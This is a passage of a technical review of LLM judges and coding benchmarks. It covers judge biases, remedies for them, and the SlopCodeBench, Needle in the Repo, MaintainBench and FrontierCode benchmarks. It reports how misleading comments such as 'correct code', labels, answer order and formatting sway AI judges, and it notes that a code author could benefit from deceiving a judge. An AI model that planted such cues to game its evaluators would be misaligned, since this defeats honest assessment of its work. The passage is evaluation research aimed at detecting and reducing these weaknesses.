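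Larger models were not reliably more resistant to misleading descriptions, which moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 19.1 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 11.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model. These results do not show that larger models are more easily misled, because the smaller models' accuracy had less room to change. The smaller Llama approved only 12% of correct Python programs to begin with, so no comment could have lowered that rate by more than 12 points.

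Moon and colleagues then asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging the Python programs. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. Misleading descriptions lost most of their effect, but the words "correct code" still raised approval of correct programs by 8.1 points and of incorrect ones by 6.7. The judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

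The judge worked through these tests in writing, with the comments still in view, instead of running them. Running them would have kept the comments from affecting the test results, because a comment cannot change a program's output.

### Labels in the judge's prompt

Information about an answer that is not in the code itself can also affect a judge. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) reused CodeJudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect answers for all three of its tasks. Every judge chose between two answers, although the abstract describes the judging as pointwise. The judges saw the pairs in two orders, with the correct answer first and with it second.

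The study covers twelve biases, one of which is the order of the answers. For the other eleven, a short note in the prompt described the first answer and usually contrasted it with the second. For example, one note described the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as an unrefined draft. The answers and an instruction to act as an impartial judge stayed the same.

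The table gives two judges' accuracy on code generation. The first figure in each cell is for pairs with the correct answer first, and the second is for pairs with the correct answer second. The note described the first answer in both cases.

| Description of the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0, 44.3 | 67.5, 75.4 |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6, 8.4 | 76.4, 66.9 |
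| Refined revision | 86.9, 16.8 | 76.7, 65.5 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1, 23.9 | 71.7, 71.7 |
| Has step-by-step reasoning | 73.8, 31.7 | 74.4, 69.8 |
| Written by a well-known model | 66.1, 38.7 | 70.0, 75.7 |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 63.5, 46.2 | 67.4, 73.9 |
| In a style that 90% of developers prefer | 58.3, 47.2 | 61.3, 76.0 |
| Has rich formatting and trivia | 54.7, 50.5 | 64.0, 79.8 |
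| Focuses on the final answer | 49.1, 56.2 | 68.5, 74.3 |
| From a minority group | 48.1, 58.0 | 65.4, 79.1 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4, 72.1 | 57.6, 80.2 |

With no note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B favoured the first answer and Qwen3-4B favoured the second. A note about a confident tone made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B choose the first answer about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. By contrast, describing an answer as long and detailed made both judges less likely to choose it. The answer's length did not change, so this result shows only how the judges react to the description.

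Some of these notes would be reasonable evidence if they were true. For example, someone who knew one program was a corrected version of the other might sensibly prefer the corrected one. The notes in this experiment had no connection with correctness, so following them could not make the scores more accurate. In a real project, whether to give a judge such information depends on whether the score is meant to describe the code alone.

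#### How far the results can be trusted

The study also reports results for a third judge, a closed model labeled GPT, but these appear to contain an error. For each task, all twelve overall GPT figures equal the corresponding Qwen3-4B figures plus a constant: 12.48 points for code generation, 8.50 for code repair and 19.03 for test writing. Two different models would not react to every note identically, to two decimal places. Until someone explains or corrects the figures, the study's conclusion that a leading closed model has the same weakness lacks support.

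The Qwen3-4B results are also uncertain, because that judge gave a usable verdict only 44% of the time. It often kept writing until it reached its length limit. Zhao and colleagues left the missing verdicts out of the accuracy figures, so the figures for different notes may cover different pairs.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B almost always answered, but its average accuracy with no note was 53%, barely better than guessing. A judge that cannot tell which program is correct has little besides the note to base its answer on, so notes may affect stronger judges much less.

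Qwen3-4B's results fit this explanation. On easy code-repair pairs, the "refined revision" note changed the model's accuracy by about three percentage points or less. On hard pairs, the note raised accuracy from 43% to 62% when it described the correct answer and lowered it from 55% to 37% when it described the incorrect one.

A bias can also make a judge look more dependable. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-3B about the same code-generation pairs twice, it repeated its verdict 59% of the time. With the note about tone, that rose to 86% because the model was following the note.

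### How a bias can raise accuracy

A judge that follows an irrelevant cue will do better on a test in which the cue happens to point to the right answer. Suppose a judge chooses the labelled answer in a share q of pairs without considering the code, and judges the rest with accuracy a. Its accuracy is then

q + (1 − q)a when the label is on the correct answer, and

(1 − q)a when the label is on the incorrect answer.

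Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 70% of the time without a label, and adding a label makes it pick the labelled answer 40% of the time regardless of correctness. Its accuracy is then 82% when the label is on the correct answer and 42% when the label is on the wrong one. A researcher who tested only the first case would conclude that the label had improved the judge. If the label were on each answer equally often, accuracy would be 62%, below the 70% it scores without a label.

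Even if the correct answer carried the label in only 80% of pairs, the judge would score 74%, still higher than without the label. A benchmark that shows model names could easily raise the judge's accuracy in this way, because the better-known model may write most of the correct answers. The judge's accuracy would then fall when an unknown model produced better code.

The difference between the two accuracies is q, so testing both cases reveals the bias. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with the "refined revision" note, the difference was 70 points. Answer order accounts for some of that, since the difference was 17 points with no note.

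Accuracy can hide a bias in pointwise judging too. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, half the programs were correct, but Llama 3.1 70B approved only 33% of the Python ones. Adding the words "correct code" raised this to 63%. The judge then approved far more faulty programs, yet its accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had previously rejected too many correct ones. Reporting separate approval rates for correct and incorrect programs would reveal the change.

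### Order, length and formatting

CodeJudgeBench showed that order affects larger judges too. Mittal and colleagues, who compared judges with developers, also presented every pair of suggestions in both orders. Their accuracy figures imply that GPT-5 reversed its choice, or gave no valid one, on about 14% of code completions, 24% of edits and 17% of chat answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were about 18%, 28% and 19%.

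A test on general questions gave a more reassuring result, but it doesn't show how often individual verdicts change when the order of the answers is swapped. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. The judges preferred the first answer over the second by at most 4 percentage points. A judge with no overall preference for either position can still change many verdicts after a swap if the changes in each direction balance out. Identical answers also make a tie the obvious choice, whereas two different programs require a decision.

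Soumik also compared answers with longer versions that added no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B favored the longer version by 44 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter version by 12 points.

The largest bias concerned formatting. Four of the five judges preferred answers formatted in Markdown to plain prose with the same content, by 40 to 76 points. Markdown is a notation for headings, bold text and lists. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for code, but it could matter when a judge's input includes the model's explanation as well as its program.

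### Preference for a model's own code

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work, is harder to isolate than the effect of comments. An experimenter can add a comment and leave the rest of the program alone, but switching to a different author also changes the code.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from real differences in quality by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with independent "gold" scores for the same answers. Crupi and colleagues used a bias coefficient that does much the same for code.

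*Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality statistically and finds that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favour other models from the same family.

One possible reason for a judge's preference for its own model family is that it assigns a higher probability to text in a familiar style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes a way to test this by recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer and checking whether the preference shrinks after accounting for it. In the label experiment by Zhao and colleagues, telling Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that its own family had written the first answer did not consistently make it choose that answer. This is consistent with style mattering more than a stated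 author, but the result comes from only one small model, which had no way to check the claim.

### Which remedies help?

#### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. Soumik found that this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat questions on which people could also declare ties. On LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points because every tie counted as a mistake.

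Pairs of correct and incorrect programs are more like the pairs in LLMBar. Averaging the accuracy over both orders, as Jiang and colleagues did, avoids this penalty, and reporting the ties separately shows how often the judge was unsure. Neither method removes a bias caused by an answer's own content, such as a "correct code" comment, which stays in the program whether it is shown first or second.

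#### Controlling for length

A benchmark can estimate how much a judge favours longer answers and adjust the results to what they would be if both answers were the same length. The adjustment has to be specific to the judge, because a fixed penalty for length would suit Llama 3.3 70B but add to Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short answers.

Length can also reflect quality. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges correctly preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. Improta and colleagues found that model-written functions were often short because they left out error handling. Removing the whole effect of length from the scores could therefore reward incomplete code.

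#### Instructions and reasoning

Telling the judge to ignore a bias is easy but does not always work. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), for example, prompted its judge of code comments that short comments can be correct and that order should not matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, the judges still followed the notes despite an instruction to be impartial.

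Asking a judge for step-by-step analysis reduces bias but does not eliminate it. In Soumik's tests, it reduced the preference for Markdown from 68 to 49 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 76 to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the judges that approved programs because of the comment "correct code" had also reasoned step by step.

#### Removing comments

Deleting comments before judging would block four of the six changes that Moon and colleagues tested, but it would also remove useful information. In CodeJudgeBench, deleting comments slightly lowered the judges' average accuracy, although two of the 12, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4, became slightly more accurate.

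Evidence from other coding tasks is also mixed. *Inside Out* (2025) cites one study in which most models understood long code better without comments. In another, incorrect comments made models much worse at writing unit tests, while missing comments had little effect.

This is a reason to remove comments before judging whether code works, particularly if the author could benefit from deceiving the judge. Removing them would make no sense when judging readability, because good comments help make code readable. A benchmark could have the LLM judge correctness both with and without comments, then run tests on any program whose verdict changes. Variable names and unused functions would still need separate checks.

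Human reviewers are not a complete safeguard. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), programmers judged whether a statement about a function's result was correct. Comments did not make them more accurate overall. They were less accurate with vague comments than with exact ones, and more confident with vague comments than with none.

#### Using several judges

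A majority vote among several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 22% of the time. But a cue that misleads all of them will also mislead the majority. The cue "Correct code" increased approval by all six judges that Moon and colleagues tested, in every language, so a vote would not have removed its effect.

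Panels are more promising against self-preference if the judges come from different model families. Excluding any judge from the same family as the model that wrote the code would help further.

#### Reporting sensitivity beside accuracy

Zhao and colleagues recommend that studies report how much a judge's results change with the order of the answers, the wording of the prompt and repeated runs. Readers can then see whether the difference between two models is larger than the shift that a comment or a label can cause, although reporting doesn't remove the biases. For example, a lead of three points means little if an added comment can move the score by ten. Reporting these changes also identifies the programs whose scores change easily, so that people can test them or review them by hand.

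### Judges from 2026

No published experiment appears to have measured these biases in the leading models of late 2026 when they judge code. Moon and colleagues tested judges from early 2025 or before, and the newest models in the study by Mittal and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, have since been replaced.

Newer models are probably harder to mislead about short contest problems, because they can solve many of them and need outside cues less. Large projects may be different, because current models did little better than guessing on them in the study by Cuadron and Gupta. If judges rely on cues mainly when they cannot assess the code, as the results for Qwen3-4B suggest, a confident comment could still change many verdicts on large projects. Adding the same comments to the implementations in that study would test this.

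## How can a benchmark test whether code stays easy to change?

Most of the scores described so far come from inspecting finished code. Poor maintainability causes trouble when someone later has to change the code, so some newer benchmarks include changes in the task. SlopCodeBench makes an agent repeatedly extend its own program. Needle in the Repo gives a model a small project whose structure the model should preserve, and MaintainBench has a second model modify the first one's code. Their results show that working code is often badly structured. There is much less evidence that their structural scores predict how hard later changes will be.

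### SlopCodeBench's checkpoints

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.) Each checkpoint adds requirements. The agent writes the first version from scratch and extends its own code at every later checkpoint.

In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a tool for searching source code in five stages:

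1. Search Python files for exact text or text patterns.
2. Support JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Add more selective rules and automatic fixes.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the first checkpoint will have to rewrite much of it at the second and fifth, while one that keeps the language-specific parts separate will have less to do. The agent cannot see future requirements. It also starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code alone what it did before. Some other benchmarks give the agent clean code at each stage, so its earlier choices don't affect its later work.

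The requirements describe only what a user or another program would observe, such as the command to type and the output to expect, and don't name any internal functions or files. The tests also check only this behavior by running the finished program, and agents never see the tests or their results. Agents can therefore choose their own design. A test that called a particular function would reveal part of the intended structure and reject valid programs that lacked that function, as the `get_annotation` test did in SWE-bench Verified. The problems would work in any programming language, but the published results cover only Python.

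Orlanski and colleagues report three success rates. The strict rate is the share of checkpoints where the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later checkpoint fail. The isolated rate ignores the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only behaviour that the new requirements state or show.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

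Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function f has a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity (the number of decisions plus one), and SLOC is the number of lines of source code. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a search tool has three functions:

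| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `print_matches` | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| `find_matches` | 15 | 25 | 75 |

Only `find_matches` is above the threshold, so erosion is 75/100, or 0.75. A new feature requires five more decisions. If the agent adds them to `find_matches` in 11 extra lines, that function's mass becomes 20 × √36 = 120, and erosion rises to 120/145, or 0.83. If it writes a separate 16-line function, the new function has a complexity of 6 and a mass of 24, and erosion falls to 75/124, or about 0.60.

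Like the analyser's complexity limit, the threshold rewards splitting functions arbitrarily. Cutting the original `find_matches` into two functions with a complexity of 8 each would lower erosion from 0.75 to zero.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A static analyser flags lines that match any of 137 patterns, such as needless checks for an empty list, and a second tool finds duplicated blocks. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200, or 0.35.

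### How the agents' code changed

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed every checkpoint of any problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate, at 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%. So it usually built the main features but missed less obvious cases or broke something that had worked before.

Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a problem called `forge`, the main function of Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. In the last, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of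 seven options.

The core success rate also fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems went on, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Worse code may have caused some of this, but later requirements may also be harder, and a larger program takes longer to read. Giving the same agents a clean version of the program at each late checkpoint would separate these causes, but Orlanski and colleagues did not make that comparison.

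### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects to find out whether the decline is specific to agents. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
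| Share with rising verbosity | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in the human projects. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in the agents' programs, but by much less.

The difference in speed is hard to interpret because an agent's step is a whole checkpoint, while a human step is the gap between two randomly sampled commits. The agents also wrote small new tools, in which one large function has a big effect on erosion, while some of the human projects have up to two million lines. Orlanski and colleagues designed the verbosity patterns to catch waste in agents' code, so the patterns may miss waste that is more typical of people. Having human programmers work through the same checkpoints would be a fairer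 test.

A high score isn't always a sign of neglect, either. Hugging Face's widely used `transformers` library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it contains a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

### Instructions to write cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt told the agent to avoid faults such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The other told it to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. The table shows average results without and with the anti-slop prompt.

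| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate (%) | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.46, 0.31 | 11.2, 11.2 | $0.66, $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.24 | 10.7, 9.2 | $0.72, $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.21 | 14.8, 9.2 | $1.51, $1.68 |

The prompts led the agents to start with cleaner code but generally did not slow the decline, which still averaged 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt was the exception, and its code was better at the end than at the beginning.

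A cleaner start is still valuable. The prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion by 0.28. If erosion then rose at the agents' usual rate of 0.026 per checkpoint, it would take more than ten checkpoints to cancel that gain, and no problem in the benchmark has more than eight. The rate at which erosion rises would matter more in a project with hundreds of changes.

However, the anti-slop prompt warned agents about much of what the two measures count, so the scores may exaggerate the improvement. Two of the models also produced correct code less often with this prompt. GPT-5.5 met the strict standard on 18 checkpoints instead of 29. The planning prompt lowered the strict rate for all three models, by an average of 3.6 points.

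### Scores of newer models

Strict rates have hardly improved with newer models. The highest on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page is 16.33%, or 32 checkpoints, by GPT-6 Astra at a very high effort setting. The leaderboard does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Effort | Strict rate (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Very high | 16.33 | 0.559 | 0.158 |
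| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.80 | 0.701 | 0.229 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Very high | 12.76 | 0.495 | 0.240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.29 | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Very high | 13.27 | 0.467 | 0.240 |

Verbosity has improved the most. GPT-6 Astra's lowest verbosity score is below the human projects' average of 0.19, but every model in the table is still well above the human projects' average erosion of 0.34. Raising the effort setting lowered erosion by 0.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.21 for Claude Opus 5.5, so comparing models at different settings could be misleading.

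Verbosity scores also depend on the version of the scoring rules. An earlier copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed GPT-5.5's verbosity as 0.269. The current page lists it as 0.319, with the same erosion score. The difference is most likely due to a change in the patterns, since the current page describes 341 and the paper describes 137. The page also reports that the patterns flag 89% of GPT-5.5's lines. That figure and the 0.319 can't both be right, because verbosity includes every flagged line.

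Code with a cleaner structure can also lack features, and erosion would reflect only the cleaner structure. In a post about GPT-5.4, Orlanski describes how the model replaced tangled logic in `code_search` with a neat lookup table but dropped two capabilities that GPT-5.2's version had.

### Do erosion and verbosity predict later difficulty?

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents should do worse or spend more at the checkpoint after a high erosion score. Orlanski and colleagues tested this in an appendix. The table shows each measure's correlation with the pass rate and cost at the next checkpoint.

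| Measure | Next pass rate | Next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion has almost no relation to whether the agent passes the next tests. Squaring the correlations shows that erosion accounts for about 3% of the variation in cost, while a plain line count accounts for about 25%. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula, with different thresholds and weights for length, and the result barely changed.

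Erosion, line count and cost all rise as a problem goes on, so erosion's weak correlation with cost and line count's stronger one may not be causal. Sebastian, who tested several measures of sloppy code, also found growth in the number of lines "surprisingly effective", but warns that this measure would stop working if developers optimised for it.

The benchmark has no human ratings of the code and doesn't record how long people take to change it. Agents' costs can't substitute for this data, because an agent may easily handle a 240-line function that would confuse a person. The verbosity and erosion scores also miss some kinds of poor design. Orlanski found that Claude Opus 4.6 tended to copy and paste, which the verbosity score measures, while GPT-5.3 Codex tended to add too many layers of abstraction. Splitting logic into many small layers could even lower the erosion score.

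Erosion and verbosity therefore distinguish most agents' code from most human projects, but their validity as measures of maintainability is unproven.

### Needle in the Repo: one structural demand at a time

A benchmark can also test for a specific design decision. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 21 small C++ projects, each with a request that a programmer could satisfy either by respecting the project's structure or by taking a shortcut. Each case targets one of nine maintainability skills, such as reusing existing code, keeping responsibilities separate or limiting how much one part depends on another.

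In one case, a project already has code for checking search filters, and the model is asked to accept filters typed on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A well-structured solution splits the line into its parts and passes them to the existing code. The shortcut is to write a second set of checks. Both can give the same results today, but with the shortcut, anyone who later changes the permitted priorities has to update two places. The request includes no instruction to reuse code, so the model has to find the existing checks itself.

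The change must then pass two hidden graders. Ordinary tests check its behaviour, and a structural check written for that case looks for the shortcut. In the filter case, the structural check searches for `std::stoi`, a C++ function that converts text to a number, because the existing code already does that conversion. Ten of the cases involve a single change, and the other 11 involve a series of changes to the same code.

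The simplest case asks for an `add` function that works with four types of number, introduced over three steps. Most models wrote a separate version for each type:

```cpp
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
```

The structural check requires one general version instead:

```cpp
template <typename Number>
Number add(Number x, Number y) { return x + y; }
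```

Both approaches pass the tests, but separate versions need another definition for each new type. Zhu and colleagues report that 17 of the 23 configurations passed the tests but failed the structural check here, although one of their tables lists 13.

### The gap between working and well-structured changes

Each of the 23 configurations ran a model from one of four families, either as an agent or through direct requests. Each attempted every case once, giving 483 results.

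| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Passed both graders | 36.2% |
| Passed the tests, failed the structural check | 13.3% |
| Failed the tests, passed the structural check | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not compile | 8.7% |

Of the 239 changes that passed the tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural check. But three of the 21 cases produced 48 of the 64 failures, so different cases could have given a very different rate.

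The overall pass rates mix structural failures with ordinary bugs. Only 2 of 46 attempts succeeded in the two cases about controlling dependencies, which Zhu and colleagues call the hardest skill. But many of those attempts failed to compile or failed the tests. Similarly, the pass rate was 53.5% for single changes and 20.6% for series of changes, but there are also more chances to break something in a series.

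The set-up probably added to the bugs, because agents could read the project but not compile it or run any code, whereas a working programmer normally does both. Agents still passed 45.0% of cases, compared with 28.2% for models used through direct requests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex did best, each passing 12 of 21 cases when run as agents. Zhu and colleagues did not test models released since mid-2026.

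### What a structural check misses

A structural check can reject good code. In one case, part of the check is whether the code contains a new type with a name like `SortView`, which follows the project's conventions, so an equivalent type with an unexpected name could fail. The required design may also be debatable. The general `add` function above would accept two pieces of text and join them, so some maintainers might prefer separate versions that accept only numbers.

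The check can also accept bad code. A model could duplicate the number conversion in the filter case without using `std::stoi`, and that part of the check would miss it. A solution could also avoid the planted shortcut and still be badly written in every other respect.

Zhu and colleagues prepared good solutions, shortcuts and borderline versions, and adjusted each check until it reliably separated them. This shows that the checks work on solutions the researchers expected. They neither asked outside developers to judge the rejected code nor measured whether it took longer to extend, so the 27% is the rate at which working code broke the benchmark's own design rules.

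### MaintainBench: a second model makes the change

MaintainBench, which Wang and colleagues used to compare static measures, tests the result of a change instead of checking the code for a particular structure. A fixed second model, such as GPT-4o-mini, adapts each solution to four kinds of new requirement, including added features and stricter error handling.

The main score is pass@k after the change. The same model adapts all the programs, so differences in the score don't come from the adapter's skill, as they could in SlopCodeBench, where each agent extends its own code. A fair comparison would still include only programs that worked before the change.

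Wang and colleagues also record how many lines changed and how similar the program's syntax tree is before and after the change. Fewer changed lines may mean that the design made the new requirement easy to add, but measuring the percentage of lines changed can favor padded code. A five-line change affects 25% of a 20-line program and only 10% of a 50-line program that does the same thing. Counting the changed lines avoids this problem.

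The result also depends on the choice of adapter. A weak model may fail whatever the quality of the code, and a very strong one may succeed with almost anything, which would hide real differences. Code that is hard for either model to change may not be hard for a person, and vice versa.

The same method could supply the missing evidence for SlopCodeBench. Researchers could collect several working versions of one program with different erosion scores, then have the same agents and a group of developers add the same feature to each. If erosion measures maintainability, the high-erosion versions should take longer to change or end up with more bugs, even when the versions are about the same length.

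## How was FrontierCode built to score whether code would be merged?

For FrontierCode, released in June 2026, Cognition had maintainers set the standard for their own projects, whereas SlopCodeBench, Needle in the Repo and MaintainBench use standards that researchers chose. FrontierCode combines tests, fixed rules and LLM judges into one score, and a change gets zero if it has any fault that would stop the maintainer from merging it. This covers much more of a code review than tests can. But Cognition's launch post doesn't report how often the LLM judges agree with maintainers, and no independent study appears to have measured it.

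Latent.Space's *[AINews] FrontierCode* (2026), a newsletter connected with the project, cites METR's finding about unmergeable code as background. FrontierCode is named after FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which leading models scored below 2% in 2024.

### Tasks from 36 projects

More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode. Each task took over 40 hours. SWE-bench builds each task from a single past pull request, while the FrontierCode maintainers also drew on chains of pull requests and on informal requests.

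The agent receives a short description of the task, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's general rules for testing, formatting and style. It has to work out everything else from the existing code, as a new human contributor would. Cognition made the tasks hard by raising the quality standard instead of asking for bigger changes. The tasks require smaller changes than those in another benchmark, DeepSWE, yet agents succeed at them less often.

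The tasks form three nested sets. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50.

### The six axes and their graders

Cognition divides mergeability into six axes and matches each one to a method of grading.

| Axis | Question | Method | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the change solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which an LLM adapts for complex tasks | All the tests pass |
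| Regression safety | Does the rest of the project still work? | A command, such as one that runs the existing tests | The command reports no error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does the code build and meet the automatic style rules? | A command | The command reports no error |
| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | The agent's tests, run on the old code | The tests fail |
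| Scope | Does the change touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files, size and location | The change stays within the limits |
| Code quality | Is the code readable, well designed and consistent with the project? | An LLM judge with written instructions | The judge's score reaches a threshold |

FrontierCode generally uses tests for whatever a program can check, and LLM judges for softer qualities such as readability.

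#### Running the agent's tests on the old code

A good pull request usually includes tests, so that a later change can't bring the same bug back unnoticed. FrontierCode checks the agent's tests by running them on the project as it was before the agent's change, where they have to fail. Cognition calls this method "reverse-classical", because an ordinary test has to pass.

Suppose `find_duplicates` treats "Ana" and "ana" as different names, and the task is to make it ignore capitalization. A useful test checks that the function reports a duplicate when given both names, so it fails on the old code. A test that supplies the numbers 4, 7, 4 passes on the old code, so it can't reveal the bug and doesn't meet the criterion.

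This check needs no LLM judge, and it covers the agent's own tests, which METR's study left out. But a test that always fails would satisfy it, so a grader also has to confirm that the agent's tests pass on the finished code. Tests of a completely new function fail on the old code simply because the function doesn't exist there, so they can satisfy the check even if they test almost nothing about what the function does.

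#### Limiting the scope of a change

A maintainer has to review every line of a change, and unrelated edits take up time and can introduce bugs. The scope criterion can set three kinds of limit:

- **Files.** The change may edit only certain files, must leave others alone, or must delete some.
- **Size.** The change may not exceed a number of edited lines, added lines or edited files.
- **Location.** An LLM checks that the edits stay within part of a file, such as a single function.

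A program can check the first two exactly. In the example with capital letters, a maintainer might allow edits only to the duplicate-finding file and its tests, with a limit of 30 lines. An agent that fixed the bug in five lines and then reformatted the whole project would fail.

A line limit is crude because a sensible 31-line solution would fail too. The maintainer has to set the limit high enough to allow good solutions that nobody anticipated.

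#### Adapting the tests to the solution

Tests can reject good code because it uses a different name from the one they expect, as the `get_annotation` test did in SWE-bench Verified. FrontierCode reduces this problem with mutagent, a tool that uses an LLM to edit the tests, or sometimes the program, so that the two are compatible.

If an agent wrote a correct function but called it `read_annotation`, the original test would crash when it tried to import `get_annotation`. The LLM reads the agent's code and changes the name in the test, which then runs and compares the result with the same expected value. The final verdict comes from running the code, so the LLM doesn't judge whether the code is correct.

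The LLM can still cause a mistake by editing too much. If the function returns the wrong value and the LLM changes the expected value to match, a faulty solution will pass. Editing the program carries a similar risk, because the LLM might repair a bug while trying to fix a name. Running the tool on solutions with known faults and checking how many still fail would show how often this happens.

### How the score works

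Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. Blocking criteria cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse to merge the code. They always include correctness and can also include performance, scope or design. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities, such as style and readability, that would not necessarily stop a merge. The maintainer decides which criteria are blocking and how much weight each one has.

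A change that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Otherwise,

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

The following example uses invented criteria and weights for the task of ignoring capital letters.

| Criterion | Blocking? | Weight | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds names that differ only in capitals | Yes | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
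| Existing tests still pass | Yes | 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| Edits only the permitted files | Yes | 1 | Met | Met | Failed |
| New tests fail on the old code | No | 2 | Met | Failed | Met |
| Reuses the project's text-cleaning function | No | 1 | Met | Failed | Met |
| Names are clear | No | 1 | Failed | Failed | Met |
| **Score** | | | **90%** | **60%** | **0%** |

Changes A and C both meet criteria worth nine of the ten points, but C gets zero because it edits a forbidden file. An ordinary weighted average would give both 90%. With these weights, no change can score between 0 and 60%, because any change that meets the blocking criteria gets at least six points.

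Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocking criterion. Here it is two out of three, or 67%, while the average score is 50%. The pass rate more closely measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. The average score also gives credit for quality beyond the blocking criteria, and it can never be higher than the pass rate.

### The LOG_WARNING example

Cognition published one task in detail. It comes from a C++ project called jsonschema, where separate pieces of code printed warnings. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems. It then has to use the function for every warning in the project.

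Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened version with invented text:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
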